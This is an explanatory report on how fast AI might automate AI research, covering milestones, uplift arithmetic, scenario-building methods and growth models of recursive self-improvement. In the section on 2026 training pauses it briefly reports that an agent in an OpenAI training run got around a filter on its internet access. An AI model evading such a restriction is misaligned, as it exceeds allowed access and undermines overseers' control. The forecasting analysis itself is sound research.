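# Indicators and Scenarios for the Pace of Automated AI Research

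## What does it mean for AI to automate AI research?

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to do the work that produces better AI systems. That work, usually called AI R&D (research and development), covers finding ideas, writing code, gathering data, running experiments, training models and interpreting results. Companies that build some of the most capable models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, already use their own models for part of this work, often before releasing them to the public. Specialists disagree about how far automation will go and how it will affect the pace of progress. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026) describes a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, where participants with strong views fell into two groups. One group expected rapid progress to AI far more capable than people, while the other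 expected slower progress that levels off while people still do some important things better.

The British mathematician I. J. Good set out the idea of machines designing better machines in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), long before the technology existed. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. His argument gives a reason to think that improvement could continue without people, but it leaves open how long each round would take. If every round is harder than the last, progress could be slow. Good also assumed a machine that already surpasses people at every intellectual activity. Today's systems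 do some parts of research well and others badly, so the parts need to be considered separately.

### What AI researchers do

For *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) interviewed eight AI researchers about their daily work. They described a loop in which they form a hypothesis, design an experiment, run it, analyse the results and start again. Throughout, they also read other people's work and talk to colleagues. The loop contains smaller loops. For example, a researcher testing a new model design might hit a bug, guess at the cause and run a small experiment to check the guess before learning anything about the original idea.

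Six of the eight stressed that choosing the problem and plan is extremely important, though they said it takes little time. All eight described engineering and debugging as slow. AI could therefore do most of the hours of work in a research project without making the few decisions that determine whether that work is useful.

The interviews also record what researchers expected two years ago. All eight thought that automation over the following five years would centre on tasks such as coding and debugging. Two expected AI agents (systems that carry out many steps on their own, using tools such as a code editor) to implement whole experiments from plain-language descriptions by about 2029. Another called a productivity gain of 20 to 50% an extremely optimistic upper bound. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic states that its Claude models already match or outperform skilled people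 at executing a well-specified experiment. The two optimists' forecasts look the most accurate so far, though Anthropic is assessing its own product and eight interviews are a small sample.

A finer breakdown appeared in June 2026 with Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). Epoch AI is a research group that tracks trends in AI, and it took as its model the database in which the US government describes the tasks of about 1,000 occupations. Its list has more than sixty tasks in six categories. OpenAI has since used them to sort its own researchers' use of AI, and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives them these names:

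- Decide: what to work on, what to continue, where to put resources
- Design: research ideas and engineering specifications
- Build: code and datasets
- Run: training runs, tests, hardware, and serving models to users
- Analyze: experiments, models, deployment and outside work
- Communicate: findings, feedback, status and decisions

Between January and August 2026, the use of coding agents at OpenAI grew in every kind of research activity, but high-level planning remained a minimal fraction of the text the agents produced. This small share is weak evidence that people still do the planning, because plans are short and would make up little of the text even if agents made every decision. There is better evidence in OpenAI's direct statement that people still set its research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up a system.

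### One project from idea to result

A small project that Anthropic published in April 2026 shows how people and AI divided research work at that time. People chose the AI safety question, which was whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, and built the scale for scoring answers. The scale started at the weak supervisor's performance alone and ended at the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. A method's score was the share of that gap it recovered. For example, if the weak supervisor reached 60% and the strong model 80%, a method that reached 70% would have recovered half the gap.

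From there, Claude-based agents proposed hypotheses, designed and ran the experiments, shared findings with agents working in parallel, and chose what to try next. Two human researchers had recovered about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents recovered 97% in 800 hours of combined running time and used about $18,000 of computing power.

In Epoch's terms, people did the deciding, and agents did the designing, building, running and much of the analysis. The set-up suited the agents because a numerical score showed at once whether an idea had worked, and the experiments were cheap enough to repeat many times. Many questions inside an AI company have no such score. The result also did not carry over cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. The agents could not have learned this from the score, so somebody still had to ask whether success on the test meant anything outside it.

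### Assistance, delegation and full automation

Epoch AI rates each task on its list from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement. Epoch admits that the ratings are quite subjective, but the scale helps distinguish three things that people often confuse.

With *assistance* (levels 1 and 2), a person directs the work and reviews all of it, while AI speeds up parts of it. For example, the person might copy a snippet of code from a chatbot into an editor. With *delegation under supervision* (levels 3 and 4), AI does large parts of a task, or most of it from a general request, and a person corrects the AI along the way and approves the output.

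Anthropic illustrates the range of work that people can delegate to AI with the assignments its employees receive as they gain experience. A newcomer is told to fix a broken export button. A more experienced engineer is asked why the network slows down under heavy load and must work out how to investigate. The most senior people decide what the team should build next quarter. According to Anthropic's evidence, Claude is around the middle of this range. It needs people to supply the goal but no longer the method, and it remains well behind them at choosing goals.

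*Full automation of AI R&D* means that AI systems do all of the work and that removing the human researchers would not slow it down. This requires more than a score of 5 on every task on today's list, because new tasks may appear as the work changes and some current ones may disappear. For instance, AI systems might not need memos summarising findings for colleagues if they have other ways to inform each other. Epoch AI also acknowledges that future systems might make progress in ways that look nothing like human research, which a list of human tasks would not capture.

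AI can also speed up research before fully automating it. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* objects that Anthropic's argument does not account for the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation.

The term "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) is used for more than one of these levels. Anthropic reserves it for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy. OpenAI calls the end state "full RSI" and tracks "progress toward RSI" using measures such as its researchers' daily use of coding agents. A claim that RSI has begun may therefore mean only that engineers delegate a lot of coding to AI.

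### The milestones that forecasters use

Forecasts need milestones that either have or have not been reached, and different groups have chosen different ones. In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced two goals: an "intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028 (quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'*). OpenAI says that, by its own measurements, it has met the first goal. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, sets out a longer series of milestones with more exact tests in its *AI Futures Model* (2025). Several of these milestones depend on research taste, the skill of choosing which questions and experiments are worth pursuing and of learning from the results.

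| Milestone | Work it covers | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Research intern (OpenAI) | Well-defined research tasks under human direction | Handles tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days |
| Automated AI researcher (OpenAI) | Research on deep learning and alignment under human supervision | No numerical threshold in OpenAI's September post |
| Automated coder (AI Futures Project) | All coding at a leading AI company | Using 5% of the company's computing power, AI alone codes as productively as the human coders would without AI |
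| Superhuman AI researcher, SAR (AI Futures Project) | All AI R&D | Passes the coder test, and on 1% of computing power has the research taste of a staff in which everyone equals the best researcher |
| Top-expert-dominating AI, TED-AI (AI Futures Project) | Virtually all cognitive work | Given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the US |

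To pass the test, the automated coder has to match human coders who work *without* AI. A company whose AI passes could still slow down if it stopped using human coders, because people and AI together might outperform AI alone.

Dates for different milestones are not directly comparable. OpenAI's automated researcher would be able to set its own research questions, according to Fortune (2026), but OpenAI describes it as working under human supervision. A SAR makes human researchers obsolete. OpenAI could therefore reach its goal in March 2028, and a forecaster who expects a SAR only years later could also be right. The OpenAI date is also a target the company has set for itself, whereas a forecaster's date is when they think the milestone is as likely as not to have been reached.

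Milestones with similar names can differ greatly. In *AI 2027* the AI Futures Project forecast a "superhuman coder", a system as productive as a company whose coders were all as good as its best one, worked 30 times faster, and had 30 copies each. The group has since replaced this headline milestone with the automated coder, which has a weaker efficiency requirement. Survey answers also depend on how the milestone is worded. The AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey of AI academics in which the median date was 2047 for unaided machines that outperform people at every possible task, and 2116 for machines able to take over every human occupation. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to take over most occupations, yet the change of wording moved the answer by 69 years.

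### Uplift and acceleration

*Uplift* is how many times as much work a researcher gets done with AI as without it. *Acceleration* is how many times faster AI capabilities improve than they did in a stated earlier period. People often treat reports of uplift as evidence of acceleration, which is usually much smaller.

Suppose that coding takes 40% of the time in a project and AI makes it ten times as fast. Coding now takes 4% of the original time and the other work still takes 60%, so the project takes 64% of its former time and runs about 1.6 times as fast. This is an example of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science. If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times as fast, the whole becomes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times as fast. Even better coding tools would add little in this example, because the project would run only 1.67 times as fast if coding took no time.

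Anthropic has seen this effect in practice. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the constraint as Claude writes more code. The company's reported gains are also smaller on measures closer to useful output. Its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but in a March poll of 130 people on its research teams, the median estimate was about four times as much output as without AI. Anthropic suspects the true figure for March was somewhat lower.

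The arithmetic assumes that researchers keep doing the same projects, but their projects change somewhat. When coding becomes faster, they take on more work that consists mainly of coding, including repairs nobody had found time for. Their output then rises by a factor of more than 1.6, though they had previously judged some of the extra work not worth the effort.

Two further obstacles can keep faster researchers from producing faster progress. Experiments need computing power, and OpenAI expects this limit to matter more as others ease. Advances also become harder to find. The AI Futures Project found that it had left this out of its earlier model, which implicitly assumed that a permanent twofold uplift in software research would permanently double the growth rate of software efficiency. Suppose, for illustration, that the next doubling of efficiency would take a year without AI, and that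 each doubling needs one and a half times as much research as the one before. With a constant twofold uplift and no other growth in effort, the next three doublings take 6 months, 9 months and 13.5 months. Researchers are still twice as productive as they would be without AI, but the third doubling takes longer than the 12 months the first would have taken without it.

### Scenarios, forecasts and indicators

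A *scenario* is a coherent account of how the pace of AI progress could develop, with no claim about how likely it is. A *forecast* attaches a probability or a date to a scenario or to a milestone within it. An *indicator* is something observable whose value should differ between scenarios.

For example, Anthropic describes a scenario in which the trend in capabilities stalls while today's systems spread through the economy. The company also makes a vague forecast when it says it does not think this is likely. The length of the tasks that AI systems can complete could be an indicator, if a stall in research would affect it.

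## How are scenarios for the pace of AI research built?

A scenario in which AI research speeds up or stops is useful to a forecaster only if it shows what must be true for it to happen and what people would notice along the way. Methods for building such scenarios are still immature. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, argues that researchers do not even have clear frameworks for thinking about the likely outcomes of recursive self-improvement, by which he means one AI system creating a better one, which creates a better one still.

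A scenario builder can work through five steps:

1. Choose the quantities that drive the outcome.
2. Give each quantity a few possible states.
3. Discard combinations of states that could not occur together.
4. State the conditions that the remaining combinations take for granted.
5. Work out what an observer would see in each case.

### Four scenarios

Published scenarios go by many names, and their authors draw the boundaries in different places. Sorting them by the pace of progress makes them easier to compare. The following four labels are not standard terms in the field, but between them they cover the published range:

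- *Stalled*: progress slows because something other than research labour runs short.
- *On-trend*: progress only keeps its earlier pace, because each advance is harder to find.
- *Accelerated*: progress runs at a roughly steady multiple of its earlier pace.
- *Self-sustaining*: each improvement speeds up the next, so the pace keeps rising without more people or computing power.

In all four scenarios, AI does more of the research than it does now, so news that a company has automated more of its work is consistent with each of them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, makes the similar point that more automation may be needed just to maintain the current pace.

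The boundary between accelerated and self-sustaining progress is the hardest to locate. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) places it where a gain in AI's research ability adds enough future productivity to outweigh the growing difficulty of further progress. The boundary does not correspond to any particular level of intelligence.

### From quantities to scenarios

Suppose someone builds scenarios from three variables: how much of the research AI can do, how steeply the difficulty of new advances rises, and whether the computing power available for research keeps growing. If each variable has two possible states, there are eight combinations. This table shows where each combination would most naturally lead.

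| Computing power for research | Difficulty of the next advance | If AI does part of the research | If AI does all of the research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps growing | Rises slowly | Accelerated | Self-sustaining |
| Keeps growing | Rises steeply | On-trend | On-trend or accelerated |
| Stops growing | Rises slowly | Stalled or on-trend | Self-sustaining |
| Stops growing | Rises steeply | Stalled | Discarded |

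When AI does only part of the research, the remaining parts limit the overall speedup (Amdahl's law), so progress can reach a multiple of its old pace but cannot keep speeding up for long. That limit disappears if AI does all of the research, and the outcome then depends on the other two quantities.

The discarded combination is in the bottom right corner. Today's systems would have to improve a great deal before they could do all of the research, and with no extra computing power and steeply rising difficulty, progress would probably stall first. Someone who thinks today's systems are close to that point would keep this combination, so even choosing what to discard involves a forecast. The entry above it is also open to dispute, because it assumes that AI could keep finding better algorithms using only the experiments that existing computers can run.

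Sarma and colleagues' review applies the same method to a larger example, artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI able to do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. They ask whether scaling up current methods will be enough to reach AGI, how quickly AGI would spread through the economy, and how fast AI would improve after reaching human level. They describe two positions on the first question, two on the second and three on the third, which makes twelve combinations, but their summary keeps only four. One of the four is the view that current methods will hit fundamental limits. Some combinations drop out because, for people who hold this view, it is too early to ask how fast AI will improve beyond human level.

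The last step is to work out what an observer would see in each scenario. Suppose each new generation of models used to take 12 months. In an accelerated scenario at twice the old pace, each takes 6 months. In a self-sustaining scenario, the first might also take 6 months, and each later one 20% less time than the one before. The second generation would then arrive after 10.8 months instead of 12, a difference that an ordinary delay could hide. The fourth would arrive after 17.7 months instead of 24, which would be an obvious gap.

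How fast AI appears to improve also depends on whether the observer works at an AI company. Sarma and colleagues discuss the possibility that AI improves quickly inside companies but spreads slowly through the economy. The companies' own researchers would notice the improvement, while outsiders might see little of it until the companies released their systems.

### What limits research once AI does most of it

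Much of the disagreement between published scenarios is about what would limit research once AI does most of the work. One possible limit is work that AI cannot do. Toner and colleagues' report on the Georgetown workshop describes four possible trajectories, including one named after Amdahl's law. In this trajectory, AI writes code and runs experiments but cannot come up with whole new research programmes or operate data centres. Progress continues at a manageable pace, with people closely involved.

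Their "expanding pie" trajectory assumes instead that the list of tasks keeps growing. Each time AI takes over some of the work, people find that further progress needs a new kind of contribution that AI cannot make yet. Research may move very fast, but people remain central to it. One sign of this trajectory would be researchers spending their days on kinds of work that did not exist a few years earlier.

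The "explosion" trajectory starts from the same hard tasks but assumes that faster research soon overcomes them. AI might at first make research 20% more productive than it would be with people alone, then 10, 100 and 1,000 times as productive. In the "fizzle" trajectory, AI also automates more and more of the work, but research yields too little for the computing power and other resources it uses, so gains stop compounding and capabilities level off early. A company heading for a fizzle could therefore report the same share of automated work as one heading for an explosion.

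Research could yield too little for several reasons. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) raises the possibility that methods of feedback and evaluation cannot grow fast enough at the necessary quality. AI systems might then produce new ideas faster than anybody could tell which ones were good. The resources needed to keep the loop going could also grow explosively. Physical work, such as manufacturing better chips, would also slow the process because it cannot speed up without limit.

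In Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, the policy writer Dean Ball illustrates diminishing returns with a rough rule that ten times as much computing power raises a model's reliability from 90% to 99%, and another tenfold increase raises it to 99.9%. Optimists answer that researchers also keep finding ways to do more with the same computing power. Ball cites an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that a single company gets about four times as much from the same computing power each year when people drive the research.

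Both sides could be right. If algorithms became four times as efficient each year, the gains would match a tenfold increase in computing power after about 20 months. If automated research raised that factor to 16 a year, this would take about 10 months. The next step in reliability would still require the equivalent of ten times as much computing power as the last, but it would arrive sooner. The main uncertainty is how long researchers, human or AI, could keep finding improvements of that size.

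Ball uses the two arguments to describe a range of outcomes, from AI improving faster in familiar ways to the nature of AI changing as systems find kinds of improvement that no person designed. He asks readers to assume from the start that substantial automation is near. His reasons are that much AI research amounts to software engineering, that models have become highly competent at it, and that AI companies are sincere about their plans and honest about how much code AI already writes.

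Ball's "bearish" case is progress of the familiar kind, but it can include a dramatic acceleration. He compares the public to someone at the roadside who sees one car pass at 200 miles per hour and another at 300, and hardly notices the difference. Anthropic's most pessimistic scenario is a real stall, so the pessimistic ends of the two ranges are not equivalent.

Anthropic gives two main reasons why progress might stall. The judgement that separates a great researcher from a competent one might not emerge from more computing power and data, in which case progress would have to wait for a new idea. Chips, electricity or network capacity might also run short. On its current evidence, Anthropic considers the most likely scenario to be one where efficiency gains keep compounding while people set the direction of research and judge the results.

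In Anthropic's third future, AI systems build their own successors. The company expects the pace to depend either entirely on computing power or on how quickly the systems discover more efficient algorithms. If computing power sets the pace, progress can speed up only as new chips and data centres arrive, so research could run without any human direction and still not be self-sustaining. If better algorithms set the pace, progress could become self-sustaining.

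### One path with dates

*AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario from April 2025, follows a single path through most of these choices and puts dates on it. In the scenario, scaling up current methods produces rapid gains, AI takes over coding and then research, and each stage speeds up the next. A superhuman coder arrives in 2027.

The dates are based on *Timelines Forecast*, in which Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) extended the trend in the length of tasks that AI can complete and, separately, estimated how long AI would take to get from success on a set of research engineering tasks to success in real work. The result of the first method depends heavily on how long a task the AI must be able to complete. Lifland's central estimate was a task that would take a person ten years, while Jurkovic's was a month and a half.

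In both Lifland's and Jurkovic's models, 2027 was one of the most likely single years for a superhuman coder to arrive, but their overall median dates were later (2030 for Lifland and 2028 for Jurkovic). Anyone writing a scenario with specific dates has to choose one year for the event, even if they think it will more likely than not happen later.

The next table places the published scenarios among the four paces, with the assumption that does most to drive each.

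| Published scenario | Closest pace | Driving assumption |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | Self-sustaining | Current methods are enough for AI to take over coding and then research |
| Toner and colleagues: explosion | Self-sustaining | Faster research soon overcomes each bottleneck |
| Toner and colleagues: expanding pie | Accelerated | Progress keeps creating work that only people can do |
| Toner and colleagues: Amdahl's law | On-trend or accelerated | Some existing tasks resist automation |
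| Toner and colleagues: fizzle | Stalled | Research yields too little to drive the next round |
| Anthropic: stalled trend | Stalled | Judgement does not come from scaling, or supplies run short |
| Anthropic: compounding gains | Accelerated | People still choose directions and judge results |
| Anthropic: AI builds its successors | Self-sustaining or accelerated | AI acquires the judgement to direct research |
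| Hyperdimensional: faster but familiar progress | Accelerated | Diminishing returns limit what automation adds |
| Hyperdimensional: a change in the nature of AI | Probably self-sustaining | AI keeps finding new kinds of improvement |

No published scenario treats on-trend progress as its main case. It appears only as one reading of the Amdahl's law trajectory, even though the rising difficulty of research could easily cancel out the gains from automation. A forecaster who chose only among published scenarios might give on-trend progress too little weight.

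Some authors sort scenarios by how suddenly progress speeds up. Sarma and colleagues' review contrasts a "gradual takeoff", in which AI improves continuously over years and people can see it coming, with a "rapid takeoff", in which years of progress happen within months or weeks. The pace keeps rising in both, and either could be self-sustaining, but people have much less time to react to a rapid takeoff.

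### Assuming that nobody slows down

Each scenario also depends on conditions outside the research. Lifland and Jurkovic state at the top of their forecast that it assumes no large-scale catastrophe, no slowdown by governments or companies, and no major disruption to supply chains. In their review, Sarma and colleagues largely assume that investment and improvement will continue. They mention that tighter credit, a public backlash or regulation could end the current boom, but they do not develop a scenario in which this happens.

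A *conditional* forecast gives the probability of an event if some condition holds, which is not the event's overall probability. Suppose a forecaster gives self-sustaining progress a 40% chance by some date if nobody slows down, and a 10% chance if somebody does. If the chance that nobody slows down is 70%, the overall probability is 0.7 × 40% + 0.3 × 10%, or 31%. Reporting the 40% without its condition would overstate the forecast.

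Companies did slow down in 2026. OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that it had paused part of its reinforcement-learning training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run of this kind until 28 August. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. In late September, OpenAI announced a wider pause covering training, testing and running its most capable models with tools. According to the Press Trust of India, it did so after an agent in a training run got around a filter on its internet access.

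If measures of AI capability rise more slowly in the months after these pauses, the cause could be the companies' decisions rather than a technical limit. But two weeks is about 4% of a year, so a pause of that length in part of the training would not explain a long slump. A forecaster could record when each pause began and ended, then check whether the slowdown was limited to the models that the pause delayed.

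Whether a company slows down depends partly on its rivals. Anthropic expects it would slow or temporarily pause development if the other leading developers did so too and everyone could verify it. It believes a pause by one company alone would mainly change who is in the lead. Conitzer treats the decision to start recursive self-improvement as a game theory problem, because another party faces the same choice.

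The condition may also fail most often in the fastest scenarios, because rapid gains in capability give companies and governments more reasons to worry and therefore to intervene. *AI 2027* allows for this with two endings, in one of which the leading company slows down. Readers who remember only the story's very fast takeoff may forget that its ending depends on a decision.

### Does detail help or mislead?

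A common objection to scenarios like *AI 2027* is that vivid detail makes them seem more likely than they are. Each added event can only lower the probability of the whole scenario. If a scenario requires five independent events and each has an 80% chance, the chance that all five happen is about 33%.

People often judge a scenario more likely when it includes more detail, even though added detail cannot make it more likely. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about a possible break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union. One group estimated the chance of a break, and another the chance of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a break. The second group gave the higher probability, though a break could also have happened without an invasion. The invasion made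 the break easier to imagine by supplying a cause.

*AI 2027* argues that writing a scenario in detail exposes hidden assumptions. Someone who writes down what happens each month must decide how many AI systems the company can run, who knows about them and how the government reacts. A vague prediction of fast progress leaves these questions unanswered. Published details are also easier for other people to check. For example, the forecasters disclosed in December 2025 that a coding error had made one model's median date about nine months too early.

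This is a good reason to write detailed scenarios, but it does not make them any more likely. They mostly help readers who examine the assumptions, while a casual reader may remember only the plot. Presenting several contrasting scenarios reduces this danger because it makes it harder to treat one story as the expected future. Toner and colleagues' four trajectories do this well, though they have no dates and give critics fewer specific claims to test. Another problem raised at the workshop is that each camp can explain away evidence against its view.

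### Using scenarios without choosing between them

Scenarios can guide decisions even when nobody knows which will come true. Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, classify the ways AI contributes to its own improvement and look for policies that would work well across a range of trajectories. The RAND team's earlier review gives one example of such a policy and two of policies that depend on timing. Governments would benefit from staff who can test advanced AI whether it arrives in 2030 or 2050. Strict near-term safety requirements make sense only if it arrives early, and a wait-and-see approach to retraining workers makes sense only if it arrives late.

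Whether a policy looks reliable depends on which trajectories the planners include, and it might look reliable only because they left out the scenario in which it fails. For example, the earlier review omits a stall, although it acknowledges that a long period of stagnation would substantially change the strategic situation.

That review, which language models drafted and the RAND researchers checked and revised, also identifies several weaknesses in current methods. Small teams build the most influential forecasting models, and independent researchers have not systematically tried to reproduce the results or test them with other assumptions. Forecasters also ask too few conditional questions. Knowing that an event has a 20% chance of happening does little to help a minister decide whether a particular policy would raise or lower that chance.

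Forecasts can also change what they predict. The review's example is Moore's law, which began as an observation about how fast chips improve. Chipmakers then adopted it as a shared target, because each expected to lose to competitors if it fell behind. A widely read scenario of rapid AI progress could attract investment and speed up research, or alarm governments into slowing it down.

Scenario builders also lack basic data about the present. According to Sarma and colleagues, no disclosed AI system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successor. But the industry does not systematically report how much of its research AI does, how much computing power goes to AI-directed experiments, or how much of the improvement in models comes from AI's own ideas. Scenario builders therefore have to estimate how automated AI research is now, as well as how that will change.

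## Could AI research by AI keep speeding itself up?

Without more people or computing power, progress can keep speeding up only if better AI adds to the research workforce faster than new advances get harder to find.

*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) illustrates this with imaginary AI researchers that each write one paper a month. At first the computers can run only one of them. After two papers, the software is efficient enough for the same computers to run two. If the next doubling of efficiency needs six papers, the two researchers take three months. If the one after that needs 18, four researchers take four and a half months, so progress slows even though the workforce keeps doubling. But if each doubling needs only one and a half times as many papers as the last, the second doubling takes a month and a half and the third just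 over a month. Progress speeds up whenever each doubling needs less than twice as much research as the one before.

### The growth model

The economist Charles Jones introduced the standard equation for this problem in 1995, to describe how an economy's stock of ideas grows. Applied to AI software, it is:

*dS/dt* = *R*^λ × *S*^(1−β)

*S* is the level of software, meaning how much AI work a given set of computers can do, and *dS/dt* is how fast it improves. *R* is research effort. The exponent λ (lambda) measures the returns to effort. If λ were 1, doubling effort would double the speed of progress. λ is usually lower because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. With λ at 0.6, doubling effort makes progress only 52% faster. The exponent β (beta) measures how fast ideas get harder to find. With β at 0.4, each doubling of *S* cuts the growth rate that a given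 effort can achieve by 24%.

Dividing both sides by *S* gives the percentage growth rate, *R*^λ × *S*^(−β). When people do the research, *R* depends on hiring, and growth slows unless companies keep adding researchers. If AI does all the research on a fixed set of computers, doubling the software's efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers those computers can run. *R* then rises in proportion to *S*, and the growth rate becomes *S*^(λ−β). It keeps rising if λ is larger than β, that is, if *r* = λ/β exceeds 1.

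Each doubling then takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last. This is about 13% less time if λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, and about 15% more if the values are swapped. In both cases in the table, the first doubling takes 6 months.

| | λ = 0.6, β = 0.4 (*r* = 1.5) | λ = 0.4, β = 0.6 (*r* = 0.67) |
|---|---|---|
| Second doubling | 5.2 months | 6.9 months |
| Third doubling | 4.5 months | 7.9 months |
| Fifth doubling | 3.4 months | 10.4 months |
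| Total time for ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) | 2.9 years | 10.1 years |

The two cases are hard to tell apart at the second doubling, but one takes more than three times as long as the other to reach a thousandfold improvement.

Eth and Davidson define *r* differently, as the number of times software doubles when the total research ever done doubles. Their definition agrees with λ/β if λ is 1 or if research effort has been growing at a steady rate. The ratio determines whether progress speeds up, but how sharply it does so also depends on λ. If *r* is 1.5 and λ is 1, each doubling takes 21% less time than the last, instead of 13%.

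Progress can also be fast when *r* is below 1. Eth and Davidson give an example in which the first doubling after full automation takes a month and *r* is 0.7. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software improves about 30-fold in a little under a year. They consider this roughly comparable to the current yearly improvement in leading AI systems, which comes from more and better hardware as well as better software.

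### What past progress suggests about *r*

In principle, *r* can already be measured, even though people still do much of the research. If software and research effort both grow at steady rates, *r* is the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of effort. For example, Eth and Davidson cite a study in which the typical algorithm for large problems became 28% more efficient each year. US programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by about 7% a year, which suggests an *r* of about 4.

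Eth and Davidson took their other estimates from Epoch AI:

| Field | Central estimate of *r* | Main weakness as a guide to automated AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.4 | Covers the cost of training systems but not of running them |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 | Covers how much data systems need, not how much computing power |
| Computer chess | 0.8 | The programs did not use deep learning, the basis of today's AI |
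| Linear programming | 1.1 | Programs of this kind do not usually use deep learning |
| Logic-problem (satisfiability) solvers | 3.5 | Programs of this kind do not usually use deep learning |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 | Jobs and degrees are rough measures of research effort |

The computer vision estimate is the most relevant, but its 90% range runs from 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch AI measured effort by counting authors who had published on both vision and deep learning, so the estimate doesn't account for changes in the average researcher's ability.

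Eth and Davidson then raise the estimates for two reasons. Techniques applied after the main training run add to the gains from better training, and some improvements let AI do new things rather than the same things with less compute. Accounting for each might double *r*, and their best guess is that *r* lies between 1 and 4. Both corrections are informal judgements, but together they are large enough to raise *r* from well below 1 to well above it.

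These estimates also count only researchers and leave out computing power, which grew quickly over the same years. Some of the progress attributed to researchers may therefore have come from running more experiments. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) include both inputs in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They assume that software efficiency, research staff and computing power for experiments have each roughly tripled every year, which gives an *r* of 1, exactly on the threshold.

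### When experiments limit the pace

The better extra thought can replace experiments, the less a shortage of computing power would limit AI researchers. Economists measure how well one input can replace another with the *elasticity of substitution*, written σ (sigma). A company short of computing power can make up for it with more research labour if σ is high, but extra labour soon adds little if σ is low.

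Suppose that research effort combines labour *L* and experiments *E* with equal weights:

*R* = (½*L*^ρ + ½*E*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

If σ is 0.5, ρ is −1 and the formula becomes *R* = 1 / (½/*L* + ½/*E*). As labour grows without limit, ½/*L* shrinks towards zero and *R* approaches 2*E*, so unlimited labour at most doubles research effort. If σ is 0.8, ρ is −¼ and the same steps give a ceiling of 2^4, or 16 times. The table shows the factor by which research effort rises if labour grows but experiments do not.

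| Labour multiplied by | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.8 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 5.3 | 10 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 16 | Unlimited |

If λ is below 1, progress speeds up by a smaller factor than research effort grows. With λ at 0.6, 16 times the effort makes progress only about five times as fast.

The bottleneck also raises the threshold for self-sustaining progress. When σ is 1, effort rises only with the square root of labour, so *r* has to exceed 2 instead of 1. When σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling, and progress must eventually stop speeding up however high *r* is. Eth and Davidson halve their estimate to between 0.5 and 2 to allow for fixed hardware. Halving is the right correction if σ is 1, but it is too small if σ is much lower.

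Their main reply to the bottleneck argument is that better software also reduces the computing power that experiments need. If each doubling of efficiency halved the computing power per experiment, the number of experiments would double along with the number of AI researchers, and the threshold would return to 1. They add that researchers can learn from small experiments. For instance, OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. AI researchers with plenty of time to think could also catch design flaws before a run and stop each run once its result was clear.

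But experiments may have to grow with the models to stay useful. Eth and Davidson acknowledge that a company whose best model is many generations past GPT-3 might learn little from a test on a GPT-3-sized model. Such a company could become able to run far more experiments of the size it used to run, but no more of the larger ones it now needs.

Published estimates do not establish the value of σ. In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate it from changes in the relative price of research labour and computing power. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive in a paper that Whitfill and Wu co-wrote. The data are poor, and it is unclear whether experiments need more computing power as training runs get larger. This affects how many useful experiments a company's computers can run, and therefore the estimate of σ.

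It is similarly uncertain whether software can keep improving without larger training runs. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Hans Gundlach and others, who found that algorithms for the main phase of training improved 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. If many improvements only help at larger scales, they would run out once computing power stopped growing. Cunningham and colleagues suggest the gap could also arise because researchers looked for methods that suit large computers, which they expected to have. Researchers with a fixed set of computers would look for different methods, but nobody has had much reason to find out how well that would work, because leading companies have had more computing power almost every year.

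### Data and easy gains

Data could be another limit. Cunningham and colleagues cite the researcher Beren Millidge, who argues that most of what people call algorithmic progress is really better data. Filtering bad text out of a training set is mostly a one-time gain, but AI might be able to keep producing new exercises for models to learn from. But Cunningham and colleagues also cite a 2024 study that found most algorithmic progress helps models learn more from the data they have, in which case a shortage of data would matter less.

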